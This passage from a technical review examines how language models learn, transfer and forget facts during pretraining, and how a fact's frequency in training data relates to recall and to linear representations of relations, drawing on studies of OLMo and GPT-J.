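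*Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?* (He, He and colleagues, 2025) looked for a link with frequency in OLMo 2 models. The study used relations that hold equally in both directions: siblings, spouses, twin towns and places that share a border. It counted how often each entity's names appeared in Dolma, an 11-terabyte open corpus. Names that occurred at least 100,000 times were classed as frequent and compared with several groups of rarer names, the rarest occurring no more than 1,000 times.

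One question was whether Diego Maradona has a sibling named Raul Maradona, and its counterpart swapped the names. The researchers tried up to 36 combinations of alternative names for each fact and counted it as recognised if the model said yes to any of them. To compare the two orders, they used McNemar's test, which considers only the facts that the model recognised in one order but not the other:

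χ² = (F − B)² / (F + B)

F is the number recognised only in the original order, and B is the number recognised only in the reversed order. If F were 120 and B were 80, χ² would be 8, and a difference that large would arise by chance about once in 200 tests.

The models recognised more facts when the frequent name came first. When both names were frequent, the order made no significant difference. *Olmo and equivalent facts* (2025), from Ai2, the institute that develops the models, attributes some false answers to uneven exposure.

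This evidence is weaker than that from the fine-tuning experiments, because He and colleagues did not change the frequencies. They also counted all mentions of a name, not how often it came before or after the other name. And because the comparison uses true statements, it can't distinguish better knowledge from a greater tendency to say yes when a question starts with a famous name. Still, the result fits the idea that an obscure entity usually appears in text about a better-known one, so the model trains on little text that starts from the obscure name.

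### Language

Text in another language adds less than one might expect. In *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026) trained models from scratch on equal amounts of text in two languages. They added 2,048 invented facts, such as that a spice called Arqous comes from celery stalks. For each entity, they generated 200 to 300 short documents in each language, including advertisements, news items and forum replies, so the facts appeared in varied text within each language.

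Each fact appeared about 0, 20, 100 or 1,000 times in one language and, independently, 0, 20, 100 or 1,000 times in the other. The researchers tested the models with multiple-choice questions and fitted a straight line to the accuracy in language A:

accuracy = a + b × N_A + c × N_B

N_A and N_B are the numbers of exposures in the two languages. The score 100 × c/b is the value of an exposure in language B as a percentage of the value of one in language A. In one English–Arabic run, 100 English exposures raised English accuracy by about 4.9 percentage points and 100 Arabic exposures raised it by 0.03 points, so the score was 0.6%. The table gives the average of both directions.

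| Training languages | 360 million parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| English and Arabic | 0.9% | 5.9% |
| English and Russian | 1.9% | not tested |
| Two copies of English with separate tokens | −2.6% | −1.5% |
| English and Arabic, mapped to English words | 12.6% | 12.5% |
| English and Russian, mapped to English words | 23.3% | not tested |

A score of 0.9% means that 1,000 English exposures help a model answer in Arabic about as much as nine Arabic exposures would. Gaber and colleagues attribute this to the languages having different tokens. To show this, they trained models on two copies of English that were identical except that each word had different token numbers in each copy. Facts still failed to carry over, even though the copies had the same grammar, culture and spelling. (The scores were slightly negative because of measurement noise.) The score rose to 82.7%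 when matching tokens shared half of their embedding, and to 78.6% when they only started training with the same embedding. The lower score suggests that the embeddings diverged during training.

They then replaced each Arabic or Russian word with an English equivalent from a dictionary, keeping the original word order and grammar. This improved the scores only when the words matched in meaning. With a shuffled dictionary, the English–Arabic score fell to 3.0%, and spelling Arabic words in Latin letters gave −0.3%.

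The size of this improvement is uncertain. Accuracy rises quickly over the first few hundred exposures and then levels off, so a straight line fits poorly. A logarithmic curve fits better, but it gives an English–Arabic score at the smaller size of only 0.15% for ordinary text and 0.49% after word replacement. Gaber and colleagues prefer the straight line because the curve does not reliably estimate the value of a foreign exposure. With either fit, very little knowledge crosses between the languages in ordinary training.

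Oji and colleagues seem to have found more transfer, since their model did better in Persian on facts it knew in English. But those were real facts, and some may have been easier to guess in both languages. Their model had also learned English before it saw any Persian, whereas Gaber and colleagues trained on both languages together.

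## How facts are gained and forgotten during training

A simple count of a model's exposures to a fact doesn't show whether they came close together or many thousands of steps apart. Researchers measure how much the model forgets between exposures by testing it repeatedly during training.

### Adding invented passages to a real training run

In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) resumed training the first OLMo models, with 1 and 7 billion parameters, from early, middle and late checkpoints (after about 170 billion, 500 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens). They kept the original settings and corpus but inserted 120 passages about things that don't exist, such as the fortieth government of Mars, which GPT-4 had written in the style of Wikipedia articles. They inserted 40 passages ten times in identical form and another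 40 in ten different wordings each, with 100 steps between exposures. They inserted the last 40 only once. They then trained the models on ordinary text for another 1,500 steps.

For each passage, they wrote 15 sentences that end in a short phrase, and after every training step they measured the probability that the model gave to that phrase. The sentences test three depths of learning:

- **Memorisation:** the sentence comes word for word from the passage. One states that Mars underwent political reform under "Zorgon's leadership", and the model has to supply the last two words.
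- **Semantic generalisation:** the same sentence in different words, with the same ending.
- **Compositional generalisation:** a new sentence that should require the model to combine several statements from the passage.

The memorisation sentences test whether a fact is stored. The reworded sentences come closer to testing whether the model can extract it, but they supply most of the original context, so they are easier than a question without it. Some of the compositional sentences are also easier than intended. One only rewords a single statement from the passage about the pace of democratic change on Mars.

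Chang and colleagues measured the immediate gain from an exposure, which they call effectivity, as the rise in log probability:

gain = ℓ(peak) − ℓ(before)

Here ℓ is the logarithm of the probability of the correct phrase. The training program spreads the effect of each batch over the following steps, so the researchers took the highest value within 50 steps as the peak. They measured retention, which they call retainability, as the share of the total gain that remains t steps after the last peak:

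R(t) = [ℓ(last peak + t) − ℓ(before first exposure)] / [ℓ(last peak) − ℓ(before first exposure)]

In a hypothetical case, the log probability is −8 before the first exposure, −5 at the last peak and −6.5 after another 1,000 steps. The model has kept 1.5 of the 3 points it gained, so R is 0.5.

In the 7-billion-parameter model, each exposure produced a clear rise at all three depths, followed by a decline. The rise was largest for memorisation and smallest for compositional generalisation. When the model saw paraphrases, it did almost as well on the reworded sentences as on the original ones. The first exposure to a passage gave the largest gain, and the later gains were roughly equal to one another.

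The larger model gained more from each exposure than the smaller one. The late checkpoint did not clearly gain more per exposure than the early one, even when the researchers trained all three checkpoints at the same learning rate, the setting that determines how far each step moves the parameters. A longer training run therefore seems to teach a model more facts because it contains more exposures, not because the model learns more from each one. This may not apply to the very start of training. The smaller model's early checkpoint behaved erratically, which led the researchers to suspect that a model needs some minimum amount of training before it can acquire facts steadily.

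### How quickly the gains fade

Retention fell in a nearly straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the number of steps:

R(t₁) − R(t₂) = a × log₁₀(t₂ / t₁)

The decay constant a is the share of the original gain that the model loses each time the number of steps, t, grows tenfold. (The paper doesn't state the base of the logarithm, but only base 10 fits its other figures.) With a = 0.25, the model loses a quarter of the original gain between steps 10 and 100 and another quarter between steps 100 and 1,000. Chang and colleagues call this a power law, which is accurate for the probability itself, because when the logarithm of the probability falls in proportion to log t, the probability falls as a fixed power of t.

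The table shows the decay constants for the 7-billion-parameter model.

| Checkpoint | Text the model saw | Memorisation | Semantic | Compositional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | Identical copies | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| Early | Paraphrases | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| Middle | Identical copies | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Middle | Paraphrases | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.15 |
| Late | Identical copies | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.16 |
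| Late | Paraphrases | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.19 |

The model usually forgot facts faster after training on identical copies than on paraphrases. The researchers suggest that this helps explain why removing duplicate documents from a corpus improves models. But copies also produced a larger initial gain, and both kinds of text left the model at a similar level about 1,000 steps after the last exposure. The difference in forgetting is also less general than the paper's abstract implies. At the smaller model's middle checkpoint, gains from paraphrases faded slightly faster on two of the three tests and equally fast on the third. With smaller batches, the difference largely disappeared in the larger model too.

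The late checkpoint forgot more slowly, apparently because of its lower learning rate. When all three checkpoints used the same rate, the later ones showed no overall advantage.

Chang and colleagues also cut the batch size from 2,048 sequences to 128. The immediate gains were larger with small batches, but in most cases the model forgot faster. By extending the retention trend lines to zero, the researchers estimated that the memorisation gain for identical copies at the middle checkpoint would disappear after about 105 billion tokens with large batches and 2.8 billion with small ones.

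Most of this 37-fold difference comes from the small batches containing a sixteenth as much text. The gain would last about 25,000 training steps with large batches and 11,000 with small ones. The researchers used the same starting learning rate for both, and the small-batch model made sixteen times as many updates per token. Developers often lower the learning rate when they use smaller batches, which would probably reduce the difference.

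### Why some facts may never build up

These results suggest why models fail to learn facts in the long tail. If the gain from one exposure fades completely before the next, the model starts from the same point each time and never learns the fact, however long it trains. The learnability threshold, as Chang and colleagues call it, is the longest interval between exposures at which a model can still learn a fact.

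We can illustrate this with invented numbers. Suppose a model initially gives the right answer a probability of 0.001, and each exposure raises the log probability by 0.6. The share of this gain that remains after t steps is

R(t) = 1 − 0.25 × log₁₀ t

so all of it remains after 1 step, half after 100 steps and none after 10,000. We also assume that each gain fades independently of the others.

One fact appears once every 100 training steps. By the second exposure, the model retains 50% of the gain from the first. By the third, it retains 50% of the gain from the second exposure and 42% of the gain from the first. The table shows the probability of the right answer just before the next exposure.

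| Exposures | Steps | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.0013 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 0.0075 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 0.55 |
| 1,000 | 100,000 | 0.55 |

Another fact appears once every 100,000 steps. Each exposure raises its probability from 0.001 to 0.0018, but within 10,000 steps the probability falls back to 0.001 and stays there until the next exposure. Ten exposures over a million steps therefore produce no lasting increase.

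In this example, even a fact that recurs at intervals shorter than the threshold may never become probable enough for the model to produce it. The probability of the frequent fact levels off at 0.55, when earlier gains fade as fast as new ones are added. The probability of a fact that recurs every 1,000 steps levels off at only 0.0017. Chang and colleagues expect a fact within the threshold to keep becoming more probable until the model can produce it. For this to happen, gains would have to fade more slowly after repeated exposures. The researchers measured forgetting only after the last exposure, so their measurements can't show whether gains do fade more slowly.

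If the account is right, adding text of the same kind won't help with rare facts, because the average number of tokens between exposures stays the same. Chang and colleagues suggest that larger and more diverse corpora help because they are less skewed towards well-known facts. Kandpal and colleagues' comparison of five corpora gives little support for this, since facts that were common in one corpus were common in the others, and rare facts were rare in all of them.

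Chang and colleagues estimated the threshold by tracking forgetting for about 1,500 steps and extrapolating the line to tens of thousands. For the larger model with large batches, their estimates range from 72 billion to 1.1 trillion tokens, depending on the checkpoint, the kind of text and the test. These estimates come from passages that the model had seen ten times within 1,000 steps, whereas a rare fact gets one exposure at a time. If retention levels off instead of falling to zero, there is no threshold, and the model keeps a little of every exposure. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that the real threshold may differ from their estimates. They did not check whether the model ever gave the invented facts as answers.

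### A long wait before the first facts

The early OLMo checkpoint had already seen 170 billion tokens, whereas *How do language models learn facts?* followed models from random parameters, using invented biographies similar to Allen-Zhu and Li's. The standard model had 44 million parameters and trained for 16,000 steps on biographies of 64,000 people, or about 32 biographies per person. A program generated a new biography each time, with the sentences in random order and the person's full name in every sentence. It reserved a fifth of each person's wordings for testing.

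The researchers compared the model's loss on the facts with that of an ideal model that has learned how common each answer is but nothing about any individual. If there are 200 equally likely universities, the ideal model gives each a probability of 0.005, and its loss is ln 200, or about 5.3. Any lower loss means the trained model has learned something about particular people.

Learning went through three phases:

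- The model quickly learned which kinds of answer fit each sentence and how common they are, which brought its loss down to the ideal model's level.
- The loss then stayed there. This plateau lasted almost in proportion to the number of people in the data.
- Finally, the loss fell again as the model learned facts about individuals.

The same phases appeared with different learning rates and batch sizes, in models with up to 400 million parameters, and in a recurrent model.

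The researchers suggest that the model spends the plateau developing the attention-based connections it needs for recall. Attention sets how much each earlier token contributes to the current prediction. In the usual account of recall, an early attention layer combines the parts of a person's name, the next layers look up facts associated with that name, and a late attention layer passes on the relevant fact when the model has to predict, for example, the person's university. Training sends corrections back along the same connections. As long as the model pays little attention to the name when it predicts the university, most of the correction goes to words that don't identify the person, so learning is slow.

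To test this, the researchers trained a reference model and saved copies of it at various points. They trained a new model from scratch, but throughout training they replaced its attention weights with those that one of the saved copies produced for the same text. The new model still had to learn the facts itself. In general, the later in the plateau the copy was saved, the faster the new model learned. The new model had no plateau when the copy was saved after the reference model's plateau.

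Attention patterns copied from the first 1,000 steps were an exception. They made learning slower than an untrained model's patterns did, probably because the reference model was then attending to the words that indicate the type of fact instead of the name. Its attention to names rose during the plateau. That is only a correlation, but the replacement experiment shows that attention patterns directly affect how fast a model learns facts.

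The plateau may also help explain why Chang and colleagues found no improvement between their checkpoints. In another experiment on the biographies, which presented groups of people one after another, the model learned new groups more easily as training went on, until the falling learning rate slowed it down. The researchers attribute the easier learning to better attention patterns. The larger OLMo model, at least, had probably developed the connections it needed before its early checkpoint.

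### Some repetition helps, but at a cost to rare people

The researchers also made some people more common than others by numbering everyone and choosing person i with probability proportional to i^(−α). With α = 0, everyone is equally common, and with α = 1, frequencies follow Zipf's law. The plateau was shortest for α between 0.6 and 0.8, regardless of the number of people. With α = 0.7 and 64,000 people, the most common person appears about 2,300 times as often as the rarest.

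Uneven frequencies shorten the plateau because the same few people appear often enough for the model to learn that facts depend on names. The connections it develops then also help it learn facts about everyone else. If the frequencies are too uneven, though, the model probably just memorises facts about the people who appear most often.

After the plateau, uneven frequencies become a disadvantage. Everyone counts equally in the total, and the people the model has yet to learn about are mostly rare ones, who get fewer exposures than they would if frequencies were even. The best α is therefore a compromise, and it was higher when there were more people or fewer training steps, because the plateau then took up more of the run.

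In one experiment, researchers trained a model on biographies of 128,000 people, 8,000 of whom appeared eight times as often as the rest (about 89 biographies each, compared with 11). After 16,000 steps, the model correctly predicted the facts about the people who appeared more often, but only about half of the facts about the others. When the researchers then trained it only on the rarer people, its accuracy on them rose to nearly 70%.

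A warm-up period, in which the model trains on a small group of people before training on everyone equally, can shorten the plateau while avoiding most of the drawbacks. With 128,000 people, a model trained this way reached an accuracy of 94.9%. Leaving some people out entirely was less effective. A model trained on only 83,000 people from the start scored 97.7% on them, which is equivalent to 63.3% across all 128,000. The researchers tried only a limited range of warm-up schedules, so a better one may exist. No one knows whether this would work for a general language model, which learns many skills at once and may be past any such plateau early in training.

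The results offer a partial explanation for Allen-Zhu and Li's celebrity experiment, in which varied biographies of some people made facts about others extractable. The newer study found a similar benefit from including people who appear often in the training data, even though everyone had varied biographies. The benefit may be smaller than in the original experiment, where the other people had only one biography each.

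### Confident wrong answers arrive with the facts

A model with no information about individuals should be equally uncertain about all of them. The researchers tested this using 16,000 people who never appeared in training. During the plateau, the model's loss on these people matched that of the ideal model without individual knowledge. This loss rose above that level once the model began to learn facts about the people in its training data.

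A rise means the model had started to favour particular answers for people it had never seen. In the example with 200 universities, spreading the probability evenly gives a loss of 5.3. If the model instead gives one wrong university a probability of 0.9 and divides the remaining 0.1 equally among the other 199, the loss is about 7.6.

On average, the model was still less confident about people absent from its training data than about people included in it, so its confidence gives some indication of whether an answer is reliable. The researchers did not test how well this works for people who appear only rarely in the training data. They suspect that confident errors become more likely when a model of fixed size has to store information about more people, because their names become harder to tell apart.

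### Real facts across OLMo's checkpoints

In *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) followed real facts through the training of a later 7-billion-parameter OLMo model. They tested the model on 1,197 facts in 12 languages at checkpoints up to step 400,000, or about 1.7 trillion tokens. They measured a fact's frequency in each language by counting the training documents that contain both its subject and its object as written in that language.

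In English, the model answered about 80% of the questions correctly after 50,000 steps and improved little after that. Across all languages, the correlation between the logarithm of a fact's frequency and the probability of a correct answer was weak after 10,000 steps, 0.95 after 30,000 and 0.93 after 400,000. Part of this correlation may arise because the model performs better in English and English facts are also more frequent, but accuracy also rose with frequency within individual languages.

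This is roughly what Chang and colleagues would expect. Frequent facts quickly accumulate enough probability for the model to produce them, and extra training does little for facts that appear too rarely. However, the study can't confirm a threshold, because its questions mostly concern well-documented facts and the researchers did not vary the frequencies or track the spacing between exposures.

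They also tried to predict from frequency alone whether the model would recall a fact. For English, the best rule was to predict success if at least 108 documents contained both names, and it was right 82% of the time. But the model recalled about 80% of the English facts, so always predicting success would be almost as accurate.

In languages other than English, the model often recalled facts with counts below the cutoff, including 209 in Arabic. Liu and colleagues attribute this mainly to transfer from English. They report that the model's internal representations of a question and its English version were more similar for these facts than for rare facts it got wrong. The timing fits this explanation less well, because accuracy on these facts in Arabic, Greek and Korean passed 60% within 20,000 steps, but a clear difference in similarity appeared only after about 50,000. Many of the facts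 are also about continents or religions, where there are few possible answers and a guess is often right. There may therefore be less transfer than it appears, which would agree with the very low transfer that Gaber and colleagues found with invented facts.

Liu and colleagues don't report a plateau like the one in the biography experiments. Facts appear at very uneven frequencies in ordinary text, which should make any plateau short. The overall loss could also hide a plateau. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point to evidence that a smooth loss curve can hide sudden improvements in particular skills, which appear only when researchers measure the loss separately for different kinds of text.

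### When the loss falls but the answers get worse

Developers often update a finished model's knowledge by training it further on new documents, and they use the loss to judge progress. *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* shows how misleading the loss can be. The researchers chose 100 people and places and trained three models on current versions of about 9,000 Wikipedia pages that mention them. After each pass through the pages, they asked each model ten questions about each person or place and measured how much of the correct answer appeared in the response.

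The table gives results for OLMo 7B trained with LoRA, which Allen-Zhu and Li also used. Perplexity is derived from the loss, and lower is better.

| Passes | Perplexity | Recall, more frequent names | Recall, less frequent names |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | not given | 49% | 33% |
| 2 | 8.28 | 55% | 35% |
| 4 | 8.05 | 50% | 32% |
| 6 | 7.89 | 49% | 30% |
| 8 | 7.76 | 48% | 29% |
| 10 | 7.65 | 43% | 27% |

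Perplexity improved throughout, but after ten passes the model answered worse than before training. The pattern varied between models. With the same method, Llama 3.2 1B's average recall rose from 30% to 40% by the fourth pass and was still 40% after the tenth, while Llama 3.1 8B's hardly changed.

To test whether longer training would help, the researchers trained the 1-billion-parameter model for 100 passes on only the 100 main pages. Recall peaked at 37–38% between the third and fifth passes, then fell to 20–23%, well below its starting level.

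The model was trained on every page again in each pass and kept getting better at predicting the text, so forgetting between exposures can't easily explain this decline. The model may have memorised the wording while becoming worse at answering questions. Its accuracy on unrelated multiple-choice questions fell from 50% to below 30% within the first ten passes, so part of the drop in factual recall may come from a general loss of question-answering ability, and some of the facts could still be stored.

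The researchers' conclusion about low-frequency entities depends on how they define learning. They count an entity as learned when average recall on its ten questions reaches 60%, and less frequent entities start much further below that threshold. But average recall rose by similar amounts for frequent and less frequent entities. In the 1-billion-parameter model, the gains were 11 and 10 points, respectively, after four passes. With a method that limits how much the model changes in each pass, OLMo gained 7 and 9 points after two passes.

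The entities in the "low-frequency" group aren't very obscure either. Each appears in at least 1,000 documents, and they include Rafael Nadal, Michelle Obama and Ed Sheeran. The study is good evidence that a falling loss does not guarantee better factual recall, but it provides little evidence about facts that a model has seen only a few times.

### Why some models forget faster than others

Chang and colleagues observed gradual forgetting in OLMo, but a model in the biography experiments lost much of its knowledge within a few hundred steps of fine-tuning on biographies of new people. OLMo's batches still consisted mostly of ordinary text, which reinforced what the model already knew, while the fine-tuning data contained only the new biographies. The researchers who ran the biography experiments attribute the faster forgetting to this larger change in the data. Including some of the original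 biographies reduced how much knowledge the model had lost by the end but did not prevent the initial drop.

The model's attention patterns stayed almost the same during fine-tuning, which suggests that it could still look up facts by name but that the stored facts had changed. A tiny network without attention forgot in the same way when the researchers taught it new pairs of names and answers. In both cases, the new pairs seem to have disturbed the parameters that held the old ones. By contrast, fine-tuning the biography model on people it had already seen did not cause this rapid forgetting.

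The Wikipedia experiments don't necessarily contradict this, although they found that many of the internal connections that mattered most for recalling heads of state changed after the first pass. The tracing included connections through the layers thought to hold facts as well as those through attention, so recall could take a different route even if attention changed little. It also covered only 16 countries in one small model, too few to settle how recall changes for facts in general.

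## What frequency does to the model's internal representations

A model might correctly name the capitals of a well-documented country and an obscure one but compute the two answers in different ways. In the biography experiments, varied wording made facts readable from a person's name alone, but most of the people appeared equally often. Smith and colleagues assume in their signal-to-noise account that a concept's internal signal grows with its frequency, but they inferred this from the references that models produced. Other researchers have looked for an effect of frequency inside models, mostly by checking whether a relation takes one simple mathematical form.

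### A relation as a matrix and a vector

When a model reads "The capital of France is", each layer turns the tokens into new lists of numbers, called hidden states. The hidden state at "France" about halfway through the model represents the subject. The last layer's hidden state at the final token determines the next word, so it represents the object, Paris. The layers in between carry out a long non-linear computation. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, found that for some relations a much simpler formula gives nearly the same result:

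o ≈ β W s + b

Here s is the subject's representation, o is the object's, W is a matrix, b is a vector, and β is a single number that corrects the scale. Each relation has its own W and b, which are the same for every subject. If the country-to-capital relation has this form, the same W and b map France to Paris and Japan to Tokyo. The formula is called a linear relational embedding.

The matrix comes from calculus. For a function of one number, such as s², the tangent at s = 3 is the line 6s − 9. At s = 3.1 the line gives 9.6, very close to the true 9.61, but at s = 5 it gives 21 instead of 25. For hidden states, the slope becomes a Jacobian, a matrix that records how much each number in o changes when each number in s changes slightly. To estimate the formula for capitals, the researchers proceed as follows:

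- Choose eight countries, and prompt the model about each one after showing it the other seven with their capitals.
- For each country, record s and o, then compute the Jacobian J and the remainder o − J s.
- Average the eight Jacobians to get W and the eight remainders to get b.

This works for other countries only if the model's computation is close to linear across the whole relation. Hernandez and colleagues found that W underestimates how much the output changes, because models rescale their hidden states during the computation. To correct for this, the researchers multiply W by a factor β greater than 1.

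They test the formula on subjects that they did not use to estimate it. Faithfulness is the share of these subjects for which the formula and the full model choose the same next token. Causality is the share of attempts in which the formula can be used to change the model's answer. To make the model answer "Tokyo" for France, the researchers compute

Δs = W⁻¹ (o′ − o)

where o is the object representation for Paris and o′ the one for Tokyo. They add Δs to the representation of France and let the model continue. The attempt succeeds if "Tokyo" becomes the top answer. In practice they use an approximate inverse that ignores the weakest directions in W, which would otherwise swamp the edit.

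In GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, faithfulness exceeded 60% for almost half of 47 relations. The researchers tested only facts that the model answered correctly, yet the formula often failed for some relations, such as a company's chief executive. A model can therefore recall facts reliably without holding them in linear form. This form does not seem to depend much on how the question is phrased. *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models* (2026) reports that rewording the questions changed the results only slightly in a different test of linearity on two models.

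### A threshold in the training data

*On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (Merullo, Smith and colleagues, 2025; poster: *Linear structure of relations forms in LMs' hidden representations*) tested whether frequency explains which relations are linear. It used 25 factual relations with 10,488 different subjects and objects. It dropped a relation linking landmarks to continents because 74% of the answers were Antarctica.

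For the 1-billion and 7-billion-parameter OLMo models, they reconstructed the training batches to count how often each subject and object had appeared in the same sequence by each of eight checkpoints, from 41 billion to 2 trillion tokens. They did not have GPT-J's exact batches, so they counted pairs in its whole training corpus, the Pile. They then averaged the counts within each relation and estimated a separate formula for each relation and model, and for each OLMo checkpoint.

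The correlation between a relation's co-occurrence count and its causality score was 0.82. Above a certain average count, the mean causality score exceeded 0.9.

| Model | Average co-occurrences needed |
|---|---|
| GPT-J (6 billion parameters) | 1,097 |
| OLMo 7B | 1,998 |
| OLMo 1B | 4,447 |

(The paper's abstract gives the first two thresholds in the opposite order.) The larger OLMo model needs less than half as many co-occurrences as the smaller one, which fits the finding that larger models recall rarer facts. GPT-J's lower threshold is harder to interpret because both the corpus and the counting method were different. Relations above the threshold are very likely to be linear, but some below it are linear too.

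The co-occurrence threshold was about the same at every stage of training. If the pairs in one relation co-occur 2,000 times on average in the first 41 billion tokens, OLMo 7B should already represent this relation linearly. A relation whose pairs average 50 co-occurrences over the same tokens would need almost all 2 trillion tokens to reach the same count. The model is much better trained by then, but this does not seem to lower the number of co-occurrences required. Similarly, Chang and colleagues found that a late checkpoint did not clearly gain more from each exposure than an early one.

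The spacing may make so little difference because the gaps are short compared with the time models take to forget. In this example, the co-occurrences are about 20 million tokens apart for the first relation and a billion for the second, while Chang and colleagues estimated that the gain from an exposure takes 72 billion tokens or more to disappear. The result is therefore weak evidence about facts that a model sees only a few times in its whole training run.

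The threshold also applies to the average count over a relation, which a few famous pairs can dominate. If nine countries each appear with their capital 100 times and a tenth country does so 19,100 times, the average is 2,000. A threshold of 2,000 therefore doesn't mean that a model needs 2,000 mentions to learn any one country's capital.

### Estimating training counts from the model

If frequency predicts linear form, the quality of the linear form should also help predict frequency. Merullo and colleagues trained a regression model that uses how well the linear formulas work to estimate how often terms occurred in a language model's training data.

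| Statement | Actual count | Predicted count |
|---|---|---|
| Emma Watson went to Brown University | 80,660 | 57,867 |
| India's currency is the rupee | 36,055 | 68,523 |
| Nvidia's CEO is Jensen Huang | 1,603 | 575 |

The predictions are off by factors of 1.4, 1.9 and 2.8, but all three are in roughly the right range. Estimates like these could separate common facts from rare ones, but not a fact with 1,000 mentions from one with 2,000. The researchers picked these examples as illustrations, so the typical error may be larger.

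According to the paper's abstract, the regression's error remains low when it is applied to a different model with a different training corpus. Many developers release a model's parameters but keep its training data secret. Outsiders could use the regression to estimate what such a model was trained on, but they can't compute the measurements it requires for a model whose hidden states they can't access. The regression may transfer less reliably between models of very different sizes. OLMo 1B needs more than twice as many co-occurrences as OLMo 7B to reach the same quality, so a regression fitted to the larger model would probably underestimate the counts for the smaller one.

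### A weaker link in a newer model

*Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues, 2026) tested the link on OLMo 3 7B, a later model in the same series, using 28 relations whose subjects are named entities. The formula matched the model on 87.5% of the capitals tested (fewer than ten countries), but on only 7.5% of people's fathers.

They also developed an alternative predictor called the entity lens. It uses an unfinished statement, such as "France is known for", that doesn't specify a particular fact. The researchers use the Jacobians for several other countries to estimate which words the representation of France makes more likely. They then check how highly the lens ranks the model's answer, such as "Paris", to the actual question. The lens therefore measures how prominent an answer is in the subject's representation before anyone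 asks about it.

| Predictor | Rank correlation with faithfulness |
|---|---|
| Documents naming the subject | 0.14 |
| Documents naming the object | 0.57 |
| Documents naming both | 0.46 |
| Entity lens | 0.74 |

The correlation for documents naming both is much lower than Merullo and colleagues' 0.82, but the two figures aren't directly comparable. Merullo and colleagues predicted causality instead of faithfulness and used a different type of correlation. They also counted pairs within training sequences, while Rohweder and colleagues counted whole documents and searched only for the exact names. With only 28 relations, the true value behind the 0.46 correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.7. Still, the newer result makes it less likely that co-occurrence alone determines which relations are linear.

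The higher correlation for objects may partly reflect how many answers a relation has. The names of languages, sports and continents are common words, and relations with these as answers have only a few possible answers. A formula can often match the model when there are so few, even if the subject's representation contains little about the right one. Rohweder and colleagues found that relations with many subjects per answer tended to be more faithful than the lens predicted.

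Their explanation is that linear form depends mainly on the subject's representation. To test this, they took the formulas for a country's capital and its largest city, and combined the b from one with the matrix term from the other, using 22 countries where the two cities differ. The capital formula gave 12 correct capitals with its own matrix term, 12 with the largest-city matrix term, and none without a matrix term. These results suggest that b mostly indicates which relation is wanted, while the matrix term brings out facts about the country that several relations can use.

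This could also explain why frequency matters. If France and Paris often appear together, training may make Paris prominent in the representation of France, from which a simple formula can recover it. Rohweder and colleagues did not test this explanation. Their lens also worked less well in other models, with a correlation of 0.43 in GPT-J. In one of the Qwen models, adding a blank line before the statement raised the correlation from 0.34 to 0.66, so the results depend partly on technical choices.

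### Right answers without a linear form

The experiment with 22 countries suggests that frequency can affect how a model represents a fact even when it answers correctly. OLMo 3 named all 22 capitals correctly, but the formula reproduced only 12. It succeeded for seven of the nine countries in the original test data and for five of the 13 that Rohweder and colleagues added and describe as rarer in text. For Morocco and Ivory Coast it gave Paris, which looks like a generic association, and for Kazakhstan it repeated the country's name.

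A difference of this size would arise by chance about one time in ten, and the researchers did not compare individual countries' counts with their results. A larger test of this kind would be more informative than an average over a relation, because it could compare common and rare facts that the model answers equally well.

A linear form doesn't guarantee a correct answer either, because faithfulness measures how often the formula agrees with the model, even when the model is wrong. Faithfulness also compares only the first token. When asked where people went to university, OLMo 3 began its answer with "University" for 54 of 91 people, so a formula that always produced "University" would be faithful in more than half of the cases without identifying any institution. For presidents' years of birth and election, faithfulness was initially 100% because the first token was a space. After Rohweder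 and colleagues corrected this, it fell to 74% and 79%.

### Whether the form affects later learning

Mehri and Schütze (2026), in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, found that whether a model holds a fact in linear form may affect what it can learn next, even if it answers correctly either way. They took relations that models already knew, such as which continent a place is in, and replaced each answer with an arbitrary word, so Europe might become "crab" and Asia "zebra". They then fine-tuned a model on statements that Paris has the emblem "crab" in an invented novel, without mentioning continents, and tested whether it gave Munich the same emblem.

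Before fine-tuning, the researchers measured how accurately a simple linear classifier could read the original answers from the subjects' representations. This is a looser test than a linear relational embedding, because the classifier learns from labelled examples and only has to choose among the relation's known answers. Across 70 relations, the correlation between the classifier's accuracy and the fine-tuned model's accuracy on new subjects was between 0.87 and 0.92 in each of 11 models. The model's accuracy on the original questions was a weaker predictor, with correlations between 0.63 and 0.74.

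The classifier also helped explain individual errors. If the fine-tuned model gave Munich the emblem "zebra", Mehri and Schütze converted this back to "Asia" and checked whether Asia was among the classifier's top three answers for Munich. The converted wrong answer was in the classifier's top three for 21.5% of errors, compared with 8.8% when they shuffled the wrong answers among subjects. It was in the original model's top three for 11.5% of errors, compared with 7.3% after shuffling.

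These results suggest that a model can learn a fact well enough to answer a question but not well enough to build on it. However, the two main measurements are similar by design. The classifier and the fine-tuned model both learn from the same subjects and sort new ones into the same groups, so we should expect a strong correlation if fine-tuning uses the same features as the classifier.

Subject frequency alone does not explain the correlation. When Mehri and Schütze controlled for how often the subjects appear in a large open corpus, the correlation remained between 0.85 and 0.91. It fell to between 0.70 and 0.82 when they also controlled for recall, the number of answers and the number of training subjects. But they counted only the subjects, and Rohweder and colleagues found that subject counts predict linear form poorly, so co-occurrence could still influence both linear form and later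 learning.

### Testing for cause

The evidence linking frequency to linear form is all correlational. Relations differ in many ways besides frequency, including how many answers they have and how easily those answers can be guessed from names. Models also tend to be more accurate on linear relations, so it is hard to tell whether frequency affects linear form directly or accuracy and linear form both depend on something else.

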